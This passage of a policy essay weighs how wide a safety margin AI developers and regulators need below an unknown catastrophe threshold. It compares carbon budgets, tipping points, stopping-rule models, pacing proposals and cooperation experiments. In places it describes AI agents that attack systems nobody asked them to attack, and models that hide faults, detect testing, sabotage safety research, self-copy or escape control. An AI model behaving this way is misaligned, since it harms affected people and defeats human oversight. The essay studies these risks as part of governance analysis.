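| 83% | 300 | 30 | Limit of 1.7, margin of 3.3 |

A 50% budget therefore has no safety margin. In 2026, raising the chance of staying within the warming limit to 83% gives a margin of 100 billion tonnes, or a little over two years of emissions at the current rate of 43.3 billion tonnes a year.

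Readers can't judge the safety margin in a carbon budget without knowing how likely it is to keep warming within the limit. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the remaining budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of current emissions, but doesn't give that likelihood. If the budget gives a 50% chance of staying within 1.5°C, a government that plans to use all of it is accepting a 50% chance of exceeding the limit.

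The stated chances also leave out some of the uncertainty. They account for uncertainty about the warming per tonne, but not about how far countries will cut other gases, which the IPCC warns could raise or lower the budgets by 220 billion tonnes or more. They also exclude uncertainty about what the climate does after emissions reach zero, which could shift the budgets by up to 420 billion tonnes either way. Both figures are larger than the gap between the 50% and 83% budgets of 2021.

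Changes in method have moved the budgets by similar amounts. After allowing for emissions in the meantime, the IPCC's 2021 budget for 1.5°C was 300 to 350 billion tonnes larger than the one in its previous major assessment. Between 2020 and 2026, the 50% budget then fell by 370 billion tonnes, although people emitted only about 250 billion. Most of the other 120 billion or so came from a new estimate of how much warming air pollution has been masking. Someone who had chosen the 83% budget in 2021, for a margin of 200 billion tonnes, would have lost more than half of that margin to this revision.

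### Tipping points on both sides of 1.5°C

Governments chose 1.5°C as a limit on warming, and scientists don't expect a catastrophe to begin exactly there. The closest thing in climate science to the AI threshold is a *tipping point*, a level of warming beyond which part of the Earth system keeps changing by itself. The margin in a carbon budget reduces the chance of passing 1.5°C, but it may not protect against a tipping point below 1.5°C.

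For example, David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated in 2022 that warm-water coral reefs tip at about 1.5°C, with a range from 1.0°C to 2.0°C. *The Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2025) put the tipping point at about 1.2°C, and the world has already warmed by about 1.4°C. According to IFLScience's *Earth breaches its first climate tipping point*, the new range is 1.0°C to 1.5°C, and the chance that reefs will tip is over 99% even if warming stops at 1.5°C. A world that kept to the 83% budget and held warming to 1.5°C would therefore still almost certainly lose most of its reefs. AI companies face the same problem if they measure their buffers from a trigger level above the catastrophic threshold.

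The change in the estimate also shows that a modest margin can be too small. Suppose that in 2022 a regulator had set a limit of 1.3°C to protect the reefs, 0.2°C below the median estimate. By 2025 the median had fallen to 1.2°C, 0.1°C below that limit. The bottom of the range stayed at 1.0°C, so a limit set there would not have needed lowering. But the world had passed 1.0°C before either estimate appeared, and reefs now need it to cool back to about that level.

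Reefs are already visibly damaged. Heat stress severe enough to bleach coral affected about 84% of the world's reef area between January 2023 and September 2025, according to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026).

Scientists know less about the Greenland ice sheet. Armstrong McKay and colleagues gave a central estimate of 1.5°C of warming for its tipping point and a range from 0.8°C to 3.0°C, so today's warming is inside the range. Spreading the probability evenly over the range gives a 27% chance that the world has already passed the tipping point. Putting half of the probability below 1.5°C, to match the central estimate, raises that to 43%. Nobody can tell by looking at the ice sheet whether it has passed the tipping point, because the ice would take centuries or longer to melt.

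*Bleaching, Melting, Slowing*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), summarises the 2025 estimates. Greenland, the West Antarctic ice sheet, land permafrost and a system of North Atlantic currents may all tip just above 1.5°C. Tim Lenton, who led the 2025 report, expects current policies to bring 2.5°C to 3°C of warming later this century, according to ScienceAlert's *Mass coral die-offs confirm first breach of a major climate tipping point*. If Greenland's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in its estimated range, 2.5°C of warming gives a 77% chance of tipping it.

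The IPCC was more guarded in 2021. It had high confidence only that tipping points such as a strong increase in Antarctic melting "cannot be ruled out", and medium confidence that the Atlantic's large overturning circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. A regulator who uses maximin can move the limit on the basis of that first finding alone, but one who uses expected value also needs a probability.

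### Limits at the safe end of the range

In 2009, Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed *planetary boundaries* for nine Earth systems, including the climate, fresh water and the ozone layer. Each boundary is a limit on human pressure, set at the safe end of the range of scientific uncertainty. A zone of increasing risk lies above the boundary, followed by a zone of high risk.

The Human Quest's *The nine planetary boundaries* gives 350 parts per million (ppm) as the boundary for CO₂ in the air and 450 ppm as the high-risk line. If a threshold were equally likely to lie anywhere between the two, the median would be 400 ppm and the safety margin 50 ppm. The concentration in 2026 is 427.7 ppm, 78% of the way from the boundary to the high-risk line, so on the same assumption there would be a 78% chance that the world had already crossed the threshold.

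This is close to using maximin over a bounded range. Someone who is sure that the threshold lies between 350 and 450 ppm, and who cares only about the worst case, stops at 350 ppm. If scientists decided that the threshold might be as high as 550 ppm, the boundary would stay at 350 ppm, but the median would rise from 400 to 450 ppm, so the margin between them would double.

This differs from pure maximin because scientists have evidence for the bottom of the range. Before industrialisation, the air contained about 278 ppm of carbon dioxide. A regulator with no evidence that higher levels were safe would have had to set the limit there, so confidence that levels up to 350 ppm are safe allows 72 ppm more. METR's 20-hour lower bound is the equivalent for AI, although it covers fewer of the ways things could go wrong.

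The choice of quantity also affects how close to danger the world appears to be. Scientists also measure *radiative forcing*, the change people have made to the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. Its boundary is 1.0 and its high-risk line is 1.5, but the 2025 assessment put the actual value at 2.97. That is far inside the high-risk zone, but a government that looked only at CO₂ would conclude that the world had not yet reached it.

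Setting a cautious boundary hasn't kept people within it. CO₂ was already above 350 ppm when Rockström and colleagues proposed that limit. Katherine Richardson and colleagues found in 2023 that humanity had passed six of the nine boundaries, and PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) puts the count at seven. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) lists four in the high-risk zone: climate change, the loss of living nature, fertiliser pollution and "novel entities" such as synthetic chemicals. Only the ozone layer and airborne particles have improved over the past decade.

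### Objections to planetary boundaries

Critics object that several of these systems have no known global threshold. Clearing a forest or draining a river can ruin a region, but there may be no worldwide total at which the whole planet changes. A global average can also look safe while people in one region are in danger. For airborne particles, the world as a whole is within the boundary, but in January 2026 scientists at the Earth Commission, an international research group, confirmed a separate limit for South Asia. Above that limit, the risk of severe drought rises, according to the group's *Safe boundaries*.

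The framework's developers reply that they never meant "boundary" to mean "threshold." They considered possible thresholds when setting the climate boundary, but they set the boundaries for land and fresh water where a gradually increasing risk becomes substantial.

That answers the objection about thresholds, but it makes it harder to avoid another objection, that setting a boundary requires a value judgement. Suppose the chance of a severe drought rises smoothly from 1% to 50% as people take more water from rivers. Hydrologists can draw the curve, but the point where the risk becomes unacceptable depends on what people value. The framework is meant to set boundaries on biophysical evidence alone and leave the response to politics. The evidence can show which pressures threaten the stable conditions of the past 10,000 years, but choosing those conditions as the standard and deciding how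 much risk to them is too much are value judgements.

The limit also depends on whose safety counts. Warming below the limit that some scientists consider safe for the Earth system still harms tens of millions of people. Protecting them would require a stricter limit, even with the same evidence about ice sheets and forests.

Novel entities are the closest case to AI, because they include thousands of new substances whose effects nobody has studied. The *PHC Assets List*, a guide to the graphics in the Planetary Health Check, notes that scientists have not defined a numerical zone of increasing risk for them. Richardson and colleagues set the boundary at zero releases of substances that have not been adequately tested for safety. This puts the burden of proof on whoever introduces a substance. A regulator could adopt the same rule for AI without estimating the threshold, but would still have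 to decide which tests were adequate.

### A budget table for AI

AI assessors could already publish a table like the one for carbon. Suppose again that the threshold lies between time horizons of 20 and 2,000 hours.

| Chance that the threshold lies above the limit | Limit, if spread evenly over hours | Limit, if spread evenly over doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,010 hours | 200 hours |
| 67% | 673 hours | 91 hours |
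| 83% | 357 hours | 44 hours |
| Safe end of the range | 20 hours | 20 hours |

Publishing a likelihood with each limit would improve on trigger levels that have none. Assessors could also use the IPCC's fixed vocabulary, in which "likely" means a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%, so that each term has the same meaning in different reports.

But the 83% limit on one scale is looser than the 50% limit on the other. Until assessors agree on how to spread the probability, a government can learn very little from a stated chance of 83%. The limit at the safe end of the range, like a planetary boundary, avoids this problem, but it depends entirely on the evidence for the 20 hours. The carbon table is more informative for several reasons, most of which depend on what scientists can measure.

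CO₂ is a more stable and visible driver of risk than training compute. A tonne of CO₂ adds about the same warming no matter who emits it or when, whereas a unit of training compute produces more capability every year. If the warming from a tonne of CO₂ grew at the sixfold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for algorithms, a budget of 500 billion tonnes would shrink to 14 billion in two years even if nobody emitted anything. CO₂ also mixes into air that anyone can sample, so a country could hide its emissions but not their effect on the world total. Outsiders have no equivalent measurement that would reveal a secret training run.

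Physics explains why CO₂ warms the planet, and observations since 1850 fit the near-linear relationship between cumulative emissions and warming that carbon budgets rely on. AI developers can forecast a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, but not the abilities that come with it. In this respect the AI threshold is more like a tipping point than a carbon budget. The theory behind the budgets has weak spots too. Boris Sakschewski, lead author of the 2026 Planetary Health Check, warns that forests and soils may be losing their capacity to absorb CO₂, which would mean that current estimates of the remaining budgets are too large.

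Ice cores and sediments preserve evidence of how the Earth responded when it was warmer or colder than it is now. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice to argue against the most extreme warming. These records include times when the climate went well beyond its present state, so climate scientists have some evidence of what happens after a threshold is crossed, while AI researchers have evidence only from before any such crossing.

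**Speed.** Human activity is warming the world by about 0.27°C a decade, so a margin of 0.1°C lasts nearly four years. If AI time horizons double every four months, the faster of the rates that METR considered, they would go from the 83% limit of 44 hours to the median of 200 hours in about nine months. Annual updates are frequent enough for a carbon budget, but at that rate AI time horizons would grow eightfold between updates.

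By October 2026 a temporary breach of 1.5°C was "inevitable", according to Carbon Brief's *DeBriefed 23 October 2026* (2026). The breach could be temporary because CO₂ might be taken back out of the air. The IPCC expects that if removals exceeded emissions for long enough, the warming from CO₂ would gradually reverse, although sea level would take centuries to millennia to follow. At present this is mostly a hope, because each year new removal methods offset less than 30 minutes' worth of fossil emissions. Still, people would be alive and able to act after passing 1.5°C, as they are in the economic models where a planner accepts a high chance of tipping.

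Losing control to AI might be irreversible, so regulators shouldn't copy the likelihoods used in carbon budgets. The strictest budget in the IPCC's table leaves a 17% chance of passing 1.5°C. A 17% chance of human extinction would be 17 times the 1% ceiling on ruin. At the start of 2026, a budget with a 90% chance of staying below 1.5°C was only 10 billion tonnes, about three months of emissions, and a 99% budget, which would meet the 1% ceiling, would probably have been below zero.

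Burning fossil fuels benefits the people who use the energy, while much of the harm falls on others. Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks* (2025) warns that small island states could become completely uninhabitable, whereas rich regions mainly face damage to their infrastructure and economies. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the developers, so they have a stronger selfish reason to be careful than oil companies do. But an AI company that underestimates the danger will still expect mostly profits.

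People can also replace much of what fossil fuels give them. Growth in solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offsets around two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). A tight carbon budget therefore costs less than it did when coal and oil had no cheap competitors. Specialised AI for tasks such as drug design might similarly provide some of the medical benefits of general AI without the general abilities that make a system dangerous. If it could provide most of them, keeping a wide margin for general AI would mean giving up much less. But if curing the diseases of old age needs the same general abilities as taking control, developers have no safer substitute for general AI in that work.

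## Advancing in steps and learning along the way

Every rule so far sets the limit once, in advance. A developer could instead take a small step, pause to check for warning signs and continue only if it finds none. If that worked, a wide margin would hardly be necessary.

Advancing in small steps reduces the danger only if warning signs appear while people can still act on them. Without such signs, a developer who goes to 3 in the ten-step example has a 30% chance of crossing the threshold, whether it gets there in one leap or in thirty short advances.

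Suppose warning signs appear once a developer is within half a unit of the threshold. A developer who advances half a unit at a time will always see them before crossing, while one who advances two units at a time will see them only a quarter of the time and will otherwise cross without warning.

Warnings also have to be reliable. If the developer moves in tiny steps but misses 20% of the warnings, only a fifth of the hazard rate still counts. In the moderate case, where a catastrophe costs 4 units on top of the gains, the best place to stop is where

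1 = 0.2 × (x + 4) / (10 − x)

which gives a limit of about 7.7 instead of 3. The chance of catastrophe falls from 30% to 15%, even though the developer goes more than twice as far. Good warnings can therefore replace a margin entirely. But if the extra loss is 1,000 units, the developer shouldn't take even the first step unless people miss fewer than 1% of warnings.

Some AI dangers show early. Amodei points to the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with similar aims could have been catastrophic, and that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. Other dangerous systems may not give such a useful warning, especially if they can tell when people are testing them.

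### When the catastrophe arrives late

Even after crossing the threshold, people may not notice right away. Liski and Salanié compare the problem to skating on thin ice. The first crack may open well before the ice gives way, and a skater who hasn't noticed it will keep moving away from shore. An AI model might sabotage safety research or train its successor to share its aims, and people might not find out for months or years. The AI Futures Project wants to postpone both of these dangers.

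In Liski and Salanié's model, crossing the threshold triggers a catastrophe that arrives after a random delay. The planner sees the catastrophe but not the crossing. Liski and Salanié define the *legacy* of the past as the probability that earlier steps have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has arrived yet.

Suppose a developer takes one step with a 10% chance of crossing and then stops. If the catastrophe would be equally likely to arrive at any moment after a crossing, with a mean delay of five years, then after t quiet years

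legacy = 0.1e^(−t/5) / (0.9 + 0.1e^(−t/5))

The numerator is the chance that the step crossed the threshold and the catastrophe is still to come. The denominator is the chance of seeing no catastrophe for t years, whether or not the step crossed the threshold. The legacy starts at 10%, falls to 8.3% after one year without a catastrophe and 3.9% after five, and takes 12 years to reach 1%.

How recently a developer advanced therefore matters as much as how far. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) compares two histories that end at the same level. In one, the level rose early and then stayed almost constant, so survival is good evidence that the tipping point is still ahead. In the other, the level rose sharply just before the present, so survival provides almost no information.

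In the ten-step example, a developer at level 3 has a 30% chance of having crossed the threshold, before considering the record. With the same five-year mean delay, the legacy is about 5% for a developer who reached that level ten years ago and 26% for one who reached it a year ago. AI developers are more like the recent arrival. If the distance they have covered doubles every year, they have always covered half of it within the past year, however long the industry has gone without a catastrophe.

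### Retreat or fatalism

Without a delay, Tsur and Zemel's condition says to stop when the gain from going further equals the hazard rate times the loss. Liski and Salanié's condition adds the possibility that the damage is already on its way. Let g be the gain from one more small step, h the hazard rate and D the loss from a catastrophe. Let D′ be the extra loss that one more step adds to a catastrophe already triggered, and π the legacy. The planner stops where

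g = k/(k + r) × [(1 − π)hD + πD′]

Here k is one divided by the mean delay, and r is the annual rate at which the planner discounts the future. With a five-year mean delay and a 3% discount rate, k/(k + r) is 0.87, so the delay makes a catastrophe count for 13% less. The first term in the brackets is the danger of triggering a catastrophe, and the second is the danger of making a pending one worse.

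At level 3 in the moderate case, the next step gains 1 unit, the hazard rate is one in seven and the loss is 7 units. Leave discounting aside and suppose the legacy is 50%. The chance of newly triggering a catastrophe now costs only half a unit, because half the time the harm is already done. What the developer should do depends on D′:

- If going further doesn't worsen a pending catastrophe, the step costs 0.5 units and gains 1, so the developer should advance.
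- If each step makes it 3 units worse, the next one costs 2 units, and the developer should go back. Retreating by a step gives up 1 unit and saves an expected 1.5.

Liski and Salanié call the willingness to advance *fatalism*. In their pandemic simulation, a planner who cares mostly about the economy lets infections level off at 50 (in the model's units) when the legacy is zero, and at 110 when the health system is certain to collapse. In a similar model of carbon emissions, a planner whose cuts would do little to soften the catastrophe stops limiting emissions once the legacy passes a critical level.

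A planner who puts lives first does the opposite. Starting from 230 infections, this planner imposes a complete lockdown, and keeps it longer if the legacy is larger. If no collapse occurs, the legacy shrinks and the planner lets infections climb back to 230. A developer with a large legacy might similarly withdraw its newest model, wait, and later restore it. The earlier result that someone who has gone too far should stay put therefore holds only if a crossing is immediately obvious.

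For AI, retreat makes sense if the harm depends on how capable and widely used the systems are when a hidden failure surfaces. Retreat makes little difference if a system has already copied itself beyond anyone's reach. But the possibility that it is too late is a poor argument for carrying on when the stakes are large, because the developer would have to be nearly certain that the catastrophe was already coming. With a loss of 1,000 units and the same one-in-seven hazard rate, another step that gained 1 unit would be worth taking only if the developer were at least 99.3% sure.

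Guillouet and Martimort find a related effect in a model where crossing the tipping point raises the chance of catastrophe in every later year. As long as the tipping point is probably still ahead, survival makes the planner more cautious, because there is more left to protect. Near the end of the range where the tipping point could lie, the planner becomes almost certain of having passed it and stops being cautious. In the ten-step example, that would mean accelerating towards 10. The result depends on being sure where the range ends, and nobody is sure of that for AI.

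Liski and Salanié's results depend on assumptions that may also fail for AI: the hazard rate never falls, the delay between the crossing and the catastrophe doesn't depend on where the threshold is, the planner knows the mean delay, and there are no warnings during it. Developers could partly test this last assumption by planting known faults in their own models and timing how long their monitors take to find them. That would measure detection times only for faults people can think of, which are probably easier to find than the ones they can't.

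### Why cap speed rather than capability

If both advancing and waiting bring information, a regulator might limit how fast a developer moves as well as how far. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish *learning by doing*, which comes from scaling up a technology, from *learning by waiting*, which comes with time at a given scale. Learning by doing is risky because scaling up can't be reversed, while learning by waiting delays the benefits. Neither can fully replace the other, since some side effects appear only after a technology has been used at a large scale for long enough.

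In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator faces a company that knows at least as much as the regulator does, but cares less about harm to others or gets an outsized share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. They prove that the regulator can do no better in the worst case than to work out the path it would choose with its own information, revise that path as it learns, and forbid the company to go faster. The company may always go slower.

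The proof starts from the case where the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't. No rule can then do better than the regulator could by steering the technology directly, so no rule can guarantee more than that across all cases. The cap guarantees that much because a company that is more eager than society to advance will hold back only when it has learned something worrying, and society then gains from its restraint too.

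For example, suppose society gains 1 unit from the next advance if the technology is safe and loses 4 if it isn't, while the company gains 1 or loses 1. The regulator puts the chance of danger at 10% and allows the advance. If the company privately finds that the chance is 60%, it expects to lose 0.2 units and doesn't advance, which spares society an expected loss of 2. If it finds that the chance is 30%, it expects to gain 0.4 and goes ahead, and society's expected loss is 0.5. The cap doesn't prevent that loss, but the outcome is no worse than under the regulator's own plan, since the regulator would have gone ahead too.

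If the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive cap is also the only rule that has this guarantee and that the regulator would never want to abandon halfway. This matters because a company that expects the rules to change might rush or stall to influence them.

The guarantee depends on restrictive assumptions: a single company, a technology that is either good or bad at every scale, harms of limited size and a cap that the regulator can enforce. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't model a threshold partway along. Their theorem also doesn't determine the right speed, because the regulator must first work out its own best path, which for AI depends on the unknown location of the threshold. If neither time nor scale would teach the regulator anything, a speed limit is no use, and the best path is to go straight to the chosen maximum scale and stop there.

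Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend their model so that a bad technology can turn good over time as people develop safeguards and institutions, which happens no faster at larger scales than at smaller ones. The adaptive cap's guarantee still holds, and waiting becomes worthwhile both for the knowledge gained and for the protection developed in the meantime.

### The pacing proposals of late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, people in the AI industry were calling this kind of slowdown *pacing*. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines it as intervening to delay when developers reach a given capability level. The word covers very different speeds. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes Dean Ball, who signed an open letter in favour of pacing but had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Leicht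 (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers pacing to a pause, after which development might resume from a worse position, but complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice.

Amodei's first essay, in September, justified pacing by what researchers could now learn. He wrote that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are much more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's terms, some learning by doing had to happen before learning by waiting was worth much.

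In his second essay, in November, Amodei proposed a legal "speed limit" on self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. A company would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and an expert agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day wait. It also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its safety and security by then.

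Häggström (2026) sharply criticized the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, because even if AI needs six more generations of models to escape control, six such waits would add only 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50, and he now thought 85 was more accurate. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

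Slowing to 50 helps a driver who can see far enough ahead to brake at that speed. Häggström's driver can see almost nothing ahead, so only stopping works. He and Amodei therefore disagree partly about how visible the edge is. How long it is useful to wait depends on how long a hidden problem takes to appear. The table shows the legacy of a step with a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, if nobody takes another step during the wait.

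| Mean delay before the catastrophe | After 14 days | After 90 days | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6.5% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| One year | 9.7% | 8.0% | 3.9% |
| Five years | 9.9% | 9.6% | 8.3% |

Waiting 90 days is a good test for problems that usually surface within a month, but a poor one for slower problems. Two weeks of passive watching reveals very little in any row, though researchers who actively look for faults may find them sooner. Amodei's stated purpose is instead to keep a new model from immediately speeding up work on the next, and even a short wait does some of that. The AI Futures Project had suggested in August that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

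*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the same group, proposes slowing the research directly. Companies would log what they use their computing for, auditors would check the logs, and work on making AI more capable would get at most 15% of that computing. In an illustration with a slightly looser cap, the share for capability research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51% and the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%.

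Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They say this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge such caps to be about as good as, or slightly better than, deployment lags, which are rules against using new models for research. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows progress immediately while a lag does more in the long run.

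A slowdown can also make the steps after it more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines an AI Futures Project plan to pause software progress from about 2030 while the supply of computing keeps growing. The project estimates that every tenfold increase in computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase by 2033 would make it 25 times as fast, so if the deal to pause then broke down, a year of progress would take about two weeks. Developers would advance a long way at once, and they would learn almost nothing from surviving it about whether they had crossed the threshold. A pause meant to replace a safety margin has to limit what developers can do when it ends.

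### What a pause has to produce

The main drawback of a pause is that later gains arrive late. Suppose a developer at level 3 could eventually gain up to 7 more units. At a 3% discount rate, delaying those gains by a year reduces their value by at most 0.21 units. The loss is much larger if the later steps would bring cures.

Evidence about the threshold could easily be worth more than the smaller loss from delay. In the moderate case, the developer at 3 would stop there without further information. Suppose a year's research could reveal whether the threshold lies above or below 6.5, the midpoint of the remaining range. Half the time it would lie above, and the developer could safely gain 3.5 more units. The research is therefore worth 1.75 units on average, eight times the loss from the delay.

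If the research gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, its value falls to about 1.2 units, because a developer who trusts it will sometimes cross the threshold. This still justifies a pause when the loss from a catastrophe is 4 units. When the loss is 1,000 units, the developer can't act on a reassuring result unless the research is wrong less than about 0.35% of the time. Evidence that is excellent by the standards of most sciences might not be good enough to justify continuing.

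Safety work can make a pause worthwhile by moving the threshold further away, even if it doesn't reveal where the threshold is. But someone still has to judge whether the work succeeded, and that judgement has to be as reliable as direct evidence about the threshold.

Anthropic has used its delay mainly for this kind of protective work. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Some of those fixes may make it harder for a model to escape or be stolen, but the number of fixes doesn't show how far they moved the threshold. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also objects that Amodei claims careful work can make the risks very small without arguing for it.

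Anthropic's willingness to extend the delay past January is more valuable than the delay's length, because it ties the next step to a result instead of a date. A fixed wait of any length can end with nothing learned and no threshold moved, leaving the next step just as dangerous as before. The safeguard would be stronger if the company published the required result in advance and let outside evaluators decide whether the company had achieved it.

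## Keeping a margin when rivals share the threshold

Several companies and at least two countries are advancing towards the threshold, whereas the earlier sections assumed that a single developer or regulator chooses the limit. Each company or country keeps most of what it gains from advancing, but a catastrophe caused by any one of them would harm them all.

### Two developers in the ten-step example

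Suppose two developers build on each other's work, so that their advances add up. The threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10 combined steps. Each developer gains 1 unit for every step it takes. If the total crosses the threshold, both lose their gains and split a further loss, L, equally. If they acted together in the moderate case, where L is 4, they would stop at a total of 3, as a single developer would.

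Acting separately, neither developer wants to stop at a total of 3. The next step gains 1 unit for whoever takes it and creates an expected loss of 1 unit for the pair. The rival bears half of that loss, so the developer taking the step still expects a net gain of half a unit. If both developers reason this way, they reach a total of 5.3, which is past the median. Each then expects to gain 0.18 units, compared with 0.45 if they had stopped at 3.

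With n developers, the total advance is (10n − L)/(n + 1), or 0 if that is negative.

| Developers | Total advance if L = 4 | Chance of crossing | Total advance if L = 20 | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 5.3 | 53% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 65% | 2.5 | 25% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 87% | 7.3 | 73% |

Three developers in the moderate case would all have been better off if nobody had started, since each expects to lose about 0.1 units.

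The result depends on both developers' advances adding up toward the threshold. If the risk depended only on the most advanced system, neither developer would want to be the first to pass the level that is best for both, unless being ahead were valuable in itself.

### Unknown thresholds in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested a similar problem on 400 students in groups of ten. Each player received €11 and could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at 10 cents each and ten at €1. Every chip paid 5 cents to each player. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost about €15. When all ten players bought 15 chips and the group needed 150, everyone finished with €12.50. If nobody bought any, everyone finished €4 down. (A separate €20 fund covered such losses.)

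Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. In some groups the threshold, the loss or both were uncertain until a computerised wheel set them after everyone had paid.

| What players knew | Chips needed | Loss for each player | Average bought by a group | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
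| Threshold only | 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When a group is about to buy exactly the 150 chips it needs, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves 95 cents but loses €15. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement". Uncertainty about the size of the loss hardly matters, because the player would still lose at least €10.

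If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, or 20 cents with the 5-cent return, but the chip costs €1. The chip is worth €2 to the ten players together.

The group would have done best to buy 200 chips, enough for the highest possible threshold and a margin of 50 over the median. When only the threshold was uncertain, players proposed 166 on average, made pledges that added up to 158, and bought 77. About 82% of them bought fewer chips than they had pledged, compared with 2% when they knew both the threshold and the loss.

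### How narrow the range has to be

If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range w chips wide, each chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/w. Buying an expensive chip then pays only if

15/w + 0.05 ≥ 1

which means that w can be at most 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tried ranges on either side of that line. With a threshold between 145 and 155, four of ten groups bought enough chips to be certain of avoiding disaster, and the other six had a 30% to 80% chance of avoiding it. With a threshold between 140 and 160, no group avoided disaster, and none did with a threshold between 135 and 165.

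The figure of 15.8 comes from dividing the loss by the net cost of a chip, so a larger loss allows a wider range. If each player stood to lose €150, the range could be 158 chips wide, and even the range from 100 to 200 would be narrow enough. Rivals who have only a vague idea of where the threshold is could therefore hold back for fear of an AI catastrophe, if they all think they would lose far more from the catastrophe than from restraint. They would still need to trust one another, because a player who expects nobody else to buy chips has no reason to buy any. A rival who thinks the danger is exaggerated would also have little reason to hold back.

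Ambiguity made cooperation harder still. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011), in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, gave groups of six students €40 each and ten rounds in which to contribute. If the group missed its threshold, everyone lost 90% of what they had left. All ten groups reached a known threshold of €120. When the threshold was equally likely to be any of 13 values from €0 to €240, two groups in ten contributed €120. When another participant had set the odds and nobody playing knew them, no group did. (Reaching €120 is a slightly harsh test, since the best total with the even spread was €100.)

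An uncertain threshold may still lead to more cooperation than no threshold. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when harm only grows gradually.

### When an unknown threshold restrains everyone

Diekert (2017) is more hopeful in *Threatening thresholds?*. In the paper's example, several users share a freshwater reservoir that refills every year. If they draw too much in one year, salt water gets in and ruins it for good. They know that their present use is safe, but not how much more they could draw safely.

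One stable outcome is that everybody drains the reservoir at once, because a user who expects the others to do so gains nothing by holding back. There can also be a cautious one. If present use is valuable enough, each user prefers to keep their use unchanged as long as the others do the same. Otherwise they increase their use once and, if the reservoir survives, never increase it again. Several smaller increases would only delay the benefits.

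Diekert works out an example in which the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the possible range and extra water brings diminishing benefits. On a ten-step scale, users who start from nothing go this far in the cautious outcome:

| Users | If next year counts 95% as much as this year | If it counts 80% as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 10, certain ruin |

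The outcome therefore depends heavily on how patient the users are. Ten patient users go about one and a half steps further than one user would, but ten impatient users destroy the reservoir.

Diekert's reservoir users are safe as long as they do nothing new, whereas the students faced disaster unless they paid to prevent it. AI is more like the reservoir if today's models are safe. But the reservoir users also find out immediately whether they have crossed the threshold and can respond each year to what the others did, while AI companies may be unable to do either. Diekert also mentions an experiment by Bochet and colleagues in which people failed to coordinate on the cautious outcome, and suggests this may have been because they couldn't talk to one another.

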